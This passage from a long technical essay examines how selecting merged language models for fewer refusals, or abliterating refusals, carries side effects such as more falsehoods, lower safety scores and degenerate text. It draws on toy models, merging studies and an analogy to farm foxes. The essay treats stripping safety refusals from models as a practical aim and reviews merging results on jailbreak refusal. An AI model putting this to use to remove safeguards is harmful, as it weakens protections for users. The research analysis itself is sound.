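| Equal, independent noise in both weights | 0 | 0.6 |
| Varying amounts of one parent, τ = (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The same parent, with a separate amount for each weight | 0 | 0.6 |
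| Independent amounts of two parents, (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Varying amounts of one parent, τ = (4, −3) | −0.75 | 0 |

With the single parent (2, 1), removing two points of refusals also moves weight 2 by one unit. This produces half a point of falsehoods per point of refusals removed, even when the traits share no weight. When they do share one, each point of refusals removed produces 1.0 points of falsehoods, with 0.6 from the shared weight and 0.4 from the change in weight 2. Mixing the two weights separately eliminates the 0.4, as does adding a parent with the opposite effect on weight 2, but the 0.6 remains in both cases.

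The last row shows that a shared mechanism doesn't always force the two traits to move together. The parent (4, −3) removes four points of refusals without changing falsehoods, because its change to weight 1 adds 2.4 points of falsehoods and its change to weight 2 removes 2.4. Such an offset exists whenever the two gradients aren't parallel, and with billions of weights they almost never are. But a search that scores only refusals could find such a parent only by luck, so a developer has to measure falsehoods too. The compensating change to weight 2 may also disturb some third behavior.

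The merging formula matters too. In a plain weighted average, the parents' shares must sum to 1, so merges of parents with weights (2, 1) and (2, −1) differ only in their second weight. They all have the same refusal rate, so the search can't select on it.

Confining each edit to a few weights makes edits less likely to overlap. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on editing the facts a model has stored, analyzes when this works. Edits that share no weights are always orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. But two sparse edits can still change the same weights, and overlapping edits can also be orthogonal if their products cancel. Even orthogonal edits can change other behavior. In the two-weight model, an edit to weight 1 and an edit to weight 2 are orthogonal, but when falsehoods depend on both weights, raising either one produces more of them.

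### Why a small edit can still spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026) that, under certain conditions, ordinary training won't find the offsetting edit. They wanted to explain cases such as a model that took on a 19th-century persona after someone fine-tuned it to use archaic names for birds. Their theorem sets a minimum on spillover, which is how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's outputs elsewhere.

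Take a model whose output is a single number. Each fine-tuning example has its own gradient, which lists how the model's output on that example changes with each weight. The combinations of these gradients form the fine-tuning tangent space. With a few dozen examples and billions of weights, this is a tiny part of the space of possible changes. Spillover is half the average squared change in output on some separate set of prompts:

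Spillover = ½ E[(f_new(x) − f_old(x))²]

Tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how sensitive the model's outputs on those separate prompts are to weight changes within the tangent space. Moving the weights one unit in a given direction within the space changes these outputs by a typical (root-mean-square) amount, calculated with a straight-line approximation. γ is the smallest such amount across all directions in the space.

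The proof has four steps:

1. The edit requires some movement. Let r be the overall gap between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their new targets, and let σ be the largest change in those outputs that a one-unit move can cause. In a linear model, closing the gap takes a move of at least r/σ. In a curved one, it takes at least half that.
2. Nearly all of the movement stays inside the tangent space. Gradient descent builds each update from the examples' current gradients. These turn a little as the weights change, but the movement outside the original space grows only with the square of r. For a small enough edit, at least r/4σ of the movement lies inside.
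3. Movement inside the tangent space changes the separate prompts' outputs by at least γ times its length, by the definition of γ.
4. The model's curvature could cancel part of this change, but for a small enough edit it can't cancel most of it.

Together the steps give

Spillover ≥ c × (γr/σ)²

where c is a fixed constant. The bound depends on the size of the edit to the outputs and on the overlap. Early stopping or a small learning rate can keep the weights near their starting point, but neither changes the directions in which the edit has to act. People usually find it reassuring when fine-tuning barely moves the weights. Awasthi and colleagues use this closeness in their proof, because it is what makes the straight-line approximation accurate enough.

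The two-weight model shows how staying close to the starting weights can increase spillover. Suppose the fine-tuning prompt has gradient (1, 0), a separate prompt has gradient (0.6, 0.8), and the aim is to raise the output on the fine-tuning prompt by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights by (1, 0), which changes the separate prompt's output by 0.6, for a spillover of 0.18. Moving by (1, −0.75) would make the same edit with no spillover, but gradient descent never does this because the fine-tuning prompt's gradient for weight 2 is zero. This second move is also longer, 1.25 units against 1, so a penalty on distance would favor the one that spills over.

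To test the theorem, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on 5,000 artificial examples from two populations, A and B. They then shifted the correct answers for a few examples from A, fine-tuned the models on those examples, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. Examples in each population varied mainly along six directions, and they controlled how many of the six the populations shared. With none shared, the average squared change on B was 0.0026 in a linear model and 0.0062 in a small attention network, the type of network behind language models. With all six shared, it was about 0.15 in both.

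Awasthi and colleagues also checked other explanations. Spillover could grow as B's examples moved farther from A's, so it did not depend on their similarity. The attention network fitted both populations well when it trained on both, so B was not too hard to learn. A penalty on weight movement substantially reduced that movement, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large.

The theorem assumes squared error and an edit small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, but language models usually train on a different loss. Because γ is the smallest effect over all directions in the tangent space, a single harmless direction brings it close to zero. More examples make such a direction more likely, so the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, even if actual spillover doesn't shrink. The bound is on squared changes, so it can't show whether a model becomes more or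 less truthful. Awasthi and colleagues did not test language models and say such tests are still needed.

A merge search doesn't use gradient descent, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Two steps of the theorem's proof still apply if task vectors replace the examples' gradients. A candidate has to move some distance from the original model to lose its refusals, and if every combination of the task vectors affects some other behavior, every candidate that moves that far will also change in another behavior. Only measurement can show how sensitive other behaviors are to real task vectors.

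### What single neurons do

Until recently, interpretability researchers had a reason to expect shared mechanisms throughout a language model. Much of the model's computation runs through neurons, units that each respond to some pattern in the input and add something to the model's activations. Under a theory called superposition, a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes this view and describes each neuron as contributing to several features depending on the context. If this is right, changing a neuron to suppress one behavior would also disturb unrelated behaviors.

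*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) assumes that features overlap slightly, as superposition predicts, and derives a maximum number of edits after which changes to one fact start to disturb others uncontrollably. This maximum is proportional to the square root of the model's dimension. It describes an average, so a particular series of edits can fail earlier or go on longer. The limit would not apply to a method that could work on cleanly separated features.

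Late in 2026, several groups published evidence against that assumption. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

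More systematic work supports this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output in another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some mixed unrelated roles. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

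According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Even if the findings hold up, a neuron with one function can still contribute to many behaviors. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Removing it to make the model worse at discussing hacking tools might also affect the model's answers about the Bible. Similarly, a hypothetical neuron that detects danger in a request could contribute to refusals, safety warnings and advice to see a doctor, all without superposition.

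Behaviors also use many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons together control one behavior. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep active per token, or piece of text, to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

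Clean neurons would rule out overlap from chance packing, but not overlap from related functions. As a rough estimate, if refusals and falsehoods each depended equally on 100 of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons, drawn at random, they would share 0.02 neurons on average. In a pool made with random noise, a trait correlation of 0.5 would require 50 shared neurons, all affecting both traits in the same direction. Chance packing is very unlikely to produce that much overlap, but related functions could.

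Fine-tuning seems to use such common parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. If removing refusals works the same way, it would adjust neurons that already have other functions.

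The *Neuron Persona Library*, a crude experiment, illustrates how broadly one neuron can affect a model. It pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B separately, first up and then down, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The experiment doesn't measure the effects of ordinary edits, because the pushes were strong, there was only one question, and another language model sorted the replies.

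The neuron findings weaken the case that shared mechanisms cause side effects between unrelated behaviors, but they may still cause them between related ones. The findings have no bearing on shared ancestry, because a parent's task vector can change both refusal neurons and flattery neurons, and a merge will import both sets of changes even if no neuron affects both behaviors.

### The farm foxes

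Belyaev's silver foxes are the best-known case in which selecting for one trait seemed to change several others. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand in the cage. In the usual account, the foxes developed spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails, a changed breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. There are two shared-mechanism explanations. Belyaev believed that selecting on behavior had altered several connected systems in the body, and a later theory points to neural crest cells, embryonic cells that contribute to nearly all of the affected traits.

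*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes in Belyaev's experiment back to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. A promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. A DNA study of 24 foxes from the experiment found that all their maternal lineages came from Canada. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, their foxes were unusually friendly, and some had floppy ears as adults. Most of the package of traits therefore existed decades before Belyaev began his experiment.

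This history disproves the popular story that selection for tameness turned wild foxes into spotted, floppy-eared ones. It doesn't rule out a correlated response, because such a response requires variation that already exists. Lord and colleagues report that 12% of the selected foxes had white spots and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% for each trait in an unselected group, and those differences need some explanation. The difference in floppy ears was almost zero, with 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones having ears that were slow to stand up.

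Chance may explain why these traits appeared together in the foxes. The population went through at least three bottlenecks: when the Canadian farms began, when foxes were taken to Russia, and when Belyaev chose his founders. In such a small breeding population, a trait can become common without any selection. Belyaev was also looking for this package of traits, so the people grading the foxes may have unconsciously favored spotted ones.

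Lord and colleagues propose three criteria for a trait that results from selection on tameness. It should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. It should be more frequent in selected animals than in unselected ones. Within the selected population, tamer animals should be more likely to have it. None of the reported fox traits meets all three criteria, mostly because nobody has published the data for the last one. In a parallel experiment on rats selected for tameness, gene mapping showed that white spotting and tameness are not inherited together, which counts against both pleiotropy and close linkage, at least in rats.

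The change in breeding season has better support. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that one fox stopped breeding early when it became more fearful with age. Chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. Tameness may therefore have extended the breeding season by reducing stress, which would be mediated pleiotropy. However, no pups from matings outside the normal season survived.

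In *Straw Foxes* (2020), the anthropologist Zeder objected to how Lord and colleagues had evaluated domestication syndrome, and Wright and colleagues proposed defining it simply as a set of traits that domesticated animals share, whatever the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that even this looser definition lacks a proper comparison, because hardly anyone has established how much two equally separated populations would differ without domestication. They also cited a large study of dogs that did not find the expected link between body shape and behavior.

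For merged models, a descriptive definition is enough for some purposes. If flattery goes with low refusals throughout a pool, a user who selects for low refusals can expect the chosen model to flatter, even without knowing why the two traits go together. But the user can't tell from the correlation alone whether a pool with different parents will have the same problem.

### Telling the two causes apart in merged models

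Models are much easier to test than foxes. A developer can rebuild the pool from other parents in days and score the original model as often as needed. The table lists what each cause predicts for a side effect such as telling falsehoods, assuming that effects on behavior roughly add up.

| Test | If the cause is ancestry | If the cause is a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Use unrelated parents that also refuse little | The side effect changes size or direction, depending on the parents | A similar side effect usually returns |
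| Give each layer its own mix of parents | The link weakens | Most of the link remains |
| Add random noise to one model, with no merging | No link | The link remains |

Swapping parents is the most practical of these tests. The new parents should come from different people and different training data, since two models fine-tuned on the same uncensored chat logs will have the same combination of traits. Scoring the parents before merging also helps, just as it helps to know when a trait first appeared in the foxes. If a low-refusal parent asserts more falsehoods than its ancestor, either cause is possible, because its training data may have contained falsehoods or training away its refusals may have increased them through a shared mechanism. Finding the same problem in several unrelated parents would suggest a shared mechanism.

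Mixing models layer by layer can separate traits that came from the same parent, roughly as recombination does for chromosomes. A developer can then compare merges that take the same total amount from each parent, but in different layers, and see whether those with fewer refusals still assert more falsehoods. If they do, shared ancestry is a less likely explanation. But weights in the same layer stay together, like neighboring genes, so the correlation isn't proof of a shared mechanism.

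Random noise removes shared ancestry as a cause of correlation, but it can introduce another. Too much noise damages the model, and a damaged model may both fail to refuse and get its facts wrong, so the two traits would correlate because of the general damage. The noise has to be weak enough to leave the model fluent, and at that level refusals may hardly vary.

All of these tests need a control for chance, which the fox literature lacks. A developer can pick merges at random from the same pool and measure how far their other behaviors are from the pool average. If a merge chosen for low refusals is no further from the average than the random picks, it provides little evidence of a side effect. Any single chosen merge is weak evidence, so the comparison should cover chosen merges from several pools.

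The rise in falsehoods per point of refusals removed is a better measure for comparing pools than the correlation. In the two-weight model with a shared weight, the correlation goes from 0.6 with random noise to 0.83 with two parents, while the rise per point stays at 0.6. Real gradients involve many weights, so the rise per point would vary somewhat too. With 200 merges and a correlation of 0.5 between the measured scores, the standard error of the rise per point is about 12% of its value. With 20 merges it is about 40%, which is too large to tell whether a new set of parents has halved the side effect.

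## What merged models carry over besides the chosen trait

Most experiments on merged models test whether the merge keeps its parents' skills. Fewer also measure safety, honesty, calibration or text quality. Their published scores show what merged models inherit from real parents, and allow some rough checks of the assumption that effects are additive.

### Merges selected for skill

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, was the first to test how merging affects safety training. In each pool of models, they combined a chat model that nearly always answered harmful requests safely with one or more specialist models that often didn't. One pool mixed Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH, a science and math model, and another added WizardMath to that pair. The remaining pool mixed Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model.

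Two searches selected merges for skill alone. A grid search tried preset proportions and kept the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field. An evolutionary search, like the one Akiba and colleagues used, looked for the merge that best reproduced the specialists' answers to practice questions. Each selected merge then answered 1,733 harmful prompts, and a separate classifier judged which answers were safe.

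| Pool | Parents, % safe | Grid-search winners, % safe | Evolutionary winners, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 to 75.1 | 60.6 to 71.9 |
| Llama-3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 82.3 to 89.3 | 79.8 to 86.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 72.8 to 76.5 | 48.3 to 49.1 |

The ranges cover two or three merging formulas. Every winner was less safe than its chat parent, and several evolutionary winners were less safe than all of their parents. In the three-parent pool, the evolutionary winners also did worse than the grid-search winners on both skill tests, so greater skill did not offset the loss of safety.

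A merged model can score below every parent even without an interaction, because the parents' effects can simply add. Mistral gives 91.6% safe answers, and WizardMath and MAmmoTH score 11.6 and 26.6 points lower. If these losses add, a merge that includes both task vectors at full strength would score 53.4%, not far above the 48% to 49% that Hammoud and colleagues measured. Addition explains the two-parent pool less easily, because the worst winner there scored 4 points below MAmmoTH, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with 1,733 prompts.

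The size of the side effect also depended on which practice questions the search used. In the Llama-3 pool, replacing the generated biology questions with real exam questions raised the TIES winner's safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7% and slightly improved its accuracy, though neither set of questions had anything to do with safety. The side effect of one search is therefore of little use for predicting the side effect of another.

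Hobbyists' merges can have the same problem. Hammoud and colleagues tested a merge of seven Mistral models that people had downloaded more than 3,000 times. The share of safe answers ranged from 61.8% to 93.0% among the parents and was 53.0% for the merge.

Safe answers in these tests were mostly refusals, so the side effect, fewer refusals, would be the goal for many hobbyists. The correlation between two traits is the same whichever one a search selects for. If selecting for biology skill lowers refusals in some pool, selecting for low refusals in that pool should raise biology skill a little and also carry over the specialist parent's other traits.

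Later studies found that merged models don't always simply inherit their parents' bad traits. A parent's influence can be far out of proportion to its share of the merge, and some merges improve on traits nobody selected for.

### The larger task vector wins

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made four merges of two safety-related versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model. They trained one parent on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale. They trained the other on the WildJailbreak dataset to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data for both parents. All four merges weighted the parents equally.

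| Model | Harm level graded correctly (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal behavior but almost none of the grading behavior. Random guessing among four levels would score 25%, so a score of 12.9% or less means that the merged models usually gave no valid grade. The original model scored 0.3%, presumably for the same reason. The test therefore shows that the merged models stopped grading prompts, not that they could no longer recognize harm.

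The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so they did not oppose each other. Their cosine similarity was 0.011, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. In every layer, the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading parent's. This length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Choudhary and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the amount of training data, which was almost 262,000 examples for refusing and 9,000 for grading.

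*DisTaC*, a 2025 paper on preparing task vectors for merging, proves that when one task vector is much longer than the other, the merged vector points in almost exactly the same direction as the longer one. For example, if two perpendicular task vectors have lengths 1 and 4.5, their average lies about 13 degrees from the longer one and 77 degrees from the shorter one. If behavior responds linearly to the weights, the overall change in the model will resemble the effect of training on the longer vector's task.

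The average contains half of the shorter vector, however long the other one is. If effects added up, the linear merge would show half of each parent's change from the original, giving 39% correct grades and 44% of jailbreaks refused. The actual figures were 12.7% and 81.1%, so length alone can't explain why correct grading collapses under plain averaging. The two behaviors probably also compete. A reply to a harmful medical prompt can open with a grade or with a refusal, and the stronger tendency decides the whole reply. Half of a strong tendency to refuse can therefore still outweigh half of a weak tendency to grade.

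TIES favors the longer vector more directly. Suppose the refusing parent raises a weight by 0.004 and the grading parent lowers it by 0.001. Plain averaging gives +0.0015, whereas TIES keeps only the refusing parent's larger change. In the Gemma merge, TIES kept the refusing parent's change in 73.5% of these sign conflicts. SLERP gave almost exactly the same result as linear averaging, because the models were so similar in direction that the merging software treated them as lying on one line.

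To test the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. Merges made with linear averaging, SLERP and TIES still graded poorly, with 10.5% correct grades at best. The DARE-TIES merge reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. They interpret these results as causal support for the role of size. The support seems rather mixed to me, since three of the four merges recovered hardly any grading, and the fourth ended within a point of the original model on both refusal measures. The retrained parent also refused less even before merging. A cleaner test would shrink the original refusing vector to the other vector's length and merge again, but they leave this to future work.

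The study covers one small model and one pair of parents. Although the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, the two behaviors relied on many of the same attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. Of the model's 104 heads, the grading parent needed 76 and the refusing parent needed 63, including 46 that both needed.

Other work also shows that the size of task vectors matters. In *DisTaC*, adding a single oversized task vector made every merging method worse, by up to 14%. *Task Alignment* (2026), which merges vision models, found that all methods did best on the pair of tasks whose vectors were smallest and closest in length. Its simple baseline shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging. Hitit and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, found that most of the more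 elaborate methods brought no notable improvement over the base model when the parent models were varied and possibly conflicting. The size of the merged vector matters too. Raising the scaling in TIES quickly lengthened the merged vector and accuracy fell as it grew, whereas Hitit and colleagues found plain task arithmetic stable over a wide range of settings.

In a pool of merged models, one heavily trained parent can determine nearly all of the correlations between traits. Each parent contributes to the covariance of two traits through the product of its effects on both, so a parent with a task vector 4.5 times as long as another's contributes about 20 times as much, if the two vectors are otherwise equally relevant to the traits. Developers can compare vector lengths before merging, without running any test prompts.

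### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, built two pools of models in which several traits vary at once. They trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on pairs of better and worse answers, judged on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or one of two combinations. They then merged each set of five using thirteen methods, including one of their own.

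Helpfulness, averaged over eight tests of knowledge, math, coding and conversation, barely changed. The Llama-3 merges averaged between 58.0 and 59.9, against 58.8 for the original. The honesty test, HaluEval-Wild, checks for made-up answers. Twelve of the thirteen Llama-3 merges scored above the original's 53.5 on it, but all thirteen Mistral merges scored below their original's 62.2, even though the two models are similar and the merges used the same training data and methods.

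Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. However, their harmlessness score averages two tests that can move in opposite directions. SaladBench measures safe answers to dangerous prompts, and OR-Bench measures willingness to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. Training Mistral for honesty raised its SaladBench score from 78.1 to 84.0 and lowered its OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 60.8. The model had become more cautious, and its average harmlessness score fell because it lost more on OR-Bench than it gained on SaladBench.

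Of these tests, OR-Bench is the closest to the trait targeted in a search for fewer refusals. Across the thirteen Mistral merges, the correlation between OR-Bench and honesty, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.6, meaning that merges that refused less also tended to make more things up. Across the Llama-3 merges, the correlation is about zero. With thirteen merges, the standard error is around 0.2 to 0.3, and leaving out one merge weakens the Mistral correlation to −0.46.

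Shared ancestry could explain the Mistral result. The Mistral parent trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had the best OR-Bench score of the five, 86.1, and by far the worst honesty score, 50.6. The Llama-3 parent trained on the same data also refused much less than the original, but its honesty score rose by a point.

These scores allow a test of the covariance formula for merges, which predicts a pool's trait correlations from how far each parent differs from the original. For Mistral it predicts −0.68, close to the actual −0.63, but for Llama-3 it predicts +0.64 and the actual correlation is 0.01. The test is rough because the formula assumes merges that use varying amounts of each parent, and these merges differ mainly in method. Even so, the mixed result is a reason to score the merges themselves rather than rely on the parents' scores.

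### Mixing a chat model with its base

The simplest pool comes from merging two models, a pretrained base model and the chat model its developers fine-tuned from it. Since models mostly learn to refuse during fine-tuning, mixing some of the base model back in is an obvious way to weaken refusals. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models this way, varying the mixing proportion in steps of a tenth, but their aim was to correct overconfidence and they did not measure refusals.

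A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure this, they used expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5. The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma-3-12B.

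| Chat model's share | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (%) | 42.4 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| ECE on MMLU-Pro | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 34.7 | 35.3 | 34.9 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 19.4 | 40.7 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Hard math problems (%) | 16.3 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
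| ToxiGen, higher is safer | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| WMDP, hazardous knowledge (%) | 56.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

As the mix shifts from the base model to the chat model, calibration changes smoothly, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks near the middle, above both parents. Larger models gain more accuracy. Gemma-3-27B reached 51.9% with equal shares, compared with 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the chat model. GPQA and WMDP scores hardly change, although every Gemma merge scored slightly higher than either parent on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge.

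Scores on ToxiGen, a test of subtle hate speech, follow a very different pattern. Replacing a tenth of the chat model with base weights lowers the score by 28 points, about two thirds of the gap between the parents, while instruction following drops by less than one point. Once the chat model's share falls below 0.5, the ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3. Such a constant score suggests that the test has hit its floor and may not be able to measure further damage.

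The drop is even sharper in the Qwen2.5-7B sweep, from 82.8 to 58.1 with the first tenth of base weights. In Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's own ToxiGen results, every Qwen merge scored one to three points below the public base model's 60.3, although they write that no merge is less safe than the base. The gap is small and may be noise.

Which traits suffer also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the merge with a 0.9 chat share was highlighted because it slightly beats both parents on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and has less than half the chat model's calibration error. However, the same merge scores 39.2% on following instructions, against 73.0% for the chat model, while the equivalent Gemma merge lost almost nothing.

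Adding more than one full task vector, which pushes the merged model past the chat model, damaged nearly everything. At double strength, Gemma-3-12B followed 10.4% of instructions and solved 0.6% of the hard math problems. Scaling up an uncensored parent's task vector beyond full strength to remove the last few refusals could cause similar damage.

Two studies of reasoning models found similar jumps. In *M2A* (2026), researchers merged a model trained for agent tasks with one trained for long reasoning. As they added more of the reasoning model, the merged model's reasoning stayed about as long as the agent model's, then jumped almost to the maximum length the test allowed. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports that accuracy and length change slowly at first and then quickly in merges of Qwen3 models. Some of its merges were more accurate than the reasoning parent and used fewer words.

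Jumps like these break the correlated response formula's straight line, because two merges with nearly the same proportions can behave very differently.

### Damage behind a good average

The scores so far are averages over many prompts, so they can hide failures on individual ones. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that merging can cause local text degeneration, which usually means repetitive or incoherent output, even when overall performance appears to improve. They used three merging methods on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, so the problem isn't limited to small models or to one method. A search for fewer refusals that counts them by stock phrases could even favor degenerate output, since it may contain none of those phrases.

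Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to a model's internals. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its math version and, separately, with its coding version, using five methods each time. On five benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their parents. TIES and DARE-TIES, the more elaborate methods, did worst and often scored below both parents.

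They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech or sentence structure, from the activations in each model's last layer. Merges could beat both parents on word and sentence structure, and nearly all the merges with the math model did. Across models, the strongest correlations between these classifier results and the benchmark scores were only 0.14 to 0.33. The weak correlations are not very surprising, because a model can encode grammar well and still fail at competition math. But they mean that intact internal representations are poor evidence of intact behavior, so a developer can't skip the behavioral tests.

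### What the winner of a search would look like

These studies mostly describe what particular merges do, but someone searching for a merge without refusals needs to know how the selected merge differs from the other candidates. Hammoud and colleagues came closest, since real searches selected their merges. However, those searches selected for skill, and the published safety scores cover only the selected merges. No published study seems to have selected merges for the absence of a behavior and then measured everything else about the one it kept.

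The tables in the other papers allow a rough reconstruction. Someone picking the merge with the highest OR-Bench score from either of Yang and colleagues' two pools would have picked the one made with DELLA-TIES, a relative of DARE-TIES.

| | Original | Average of 13 merges | Merge with the highest OR-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, OR-Bench | 27.0 | 48.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3, honesty | 53.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
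| Llama-3, SaladBench | 91.2 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| Mistral, OR-Bench | 74.7 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, honesty | 62.2 | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| Mistral, SaladBench | 78.1 | 82.7 | 82.0 |

Both winners were less honest than their pool's average, by 2.2 points on Llama-3 and 4.1 on Mistral. Comparing the Llama-3 winner only with the original model would have hidden this drop, because merging had raised honesty across the pool and selection removed most of that gain. On Mistral, merging and selection both lowered honesty, and selection accounted for about two thirds of the total drop. These results are consistent with a correlated response, but two winners made by the same method are weak evidence for a general rule.

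The base-and-chat sweeps give a different result. If someone had picked the merge with the highest MMLU-Pro accuracy out of the nine, the Gemma-3-12B pick would score 43 points below the chat model on ToxiGen. The average merge is already 38 points below, so selection accounts for only about 5 points of the drop. For Qwen2.5-7B, the pick would score 24.5 points below the chat model, and selection accounts for none of the drop. When merging itself causes most of the drop, choosing a different merge from the same set won't help much.

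To separate the effect of merging from the effect of selection, a researcher could generate 200 merges at random from the settings a search would normally explore. Random sampling is needed because later candidates in an evolutionary search cluster around earlier winners, which would lead the researcher to underestimate how much the traits vary. The researcher would then test every merge on two separate sets of refusal prompts and on other behaviors, such as honesty, flattery, calibration and garbled text. Selecting a winner on the first set of refusal prompts and retesting it on the second would show how much of its lead was luck. Comparing the original model with the pool average would measure the effect of merging, and comparing the pool average with the winner would measure the effect of selection.

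One pool of 200 is enough to detect even a trait correlation of 0.2, which would have a standard error of about 0.07. It can't confirm that the winner follows the line, because it has only one winner. With the spreads assumed in the earlier 200-merge example, reliably detecting the winners' rise in falsehoods would take roughly half a dozen pools if the correlation is 0.5, and about thirty if it is 0.2. The pools should have different parents, or the result may describe one unusual task vector. Each evolutionary search by Hammoud and colleagues took about 45 minutes on four data-center graphics cards, so the merging itself is practical, and most of the work would be testing every candidate on behaviors that an ordinary search doesn't measure.

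## What shifts when refusals are edited out of the weights

Abliteration edits a single model, so unlike merging, it can't bring in unwanted traits from another parent. Any side effect has to come from the model itself or from an imprecise edit. Imprecision is likely, because researchers find the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. These requests also differ in subject and tone, and the direction may pick up some of those differences along with refusal.

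### Truthfulness scores fall while most others hold

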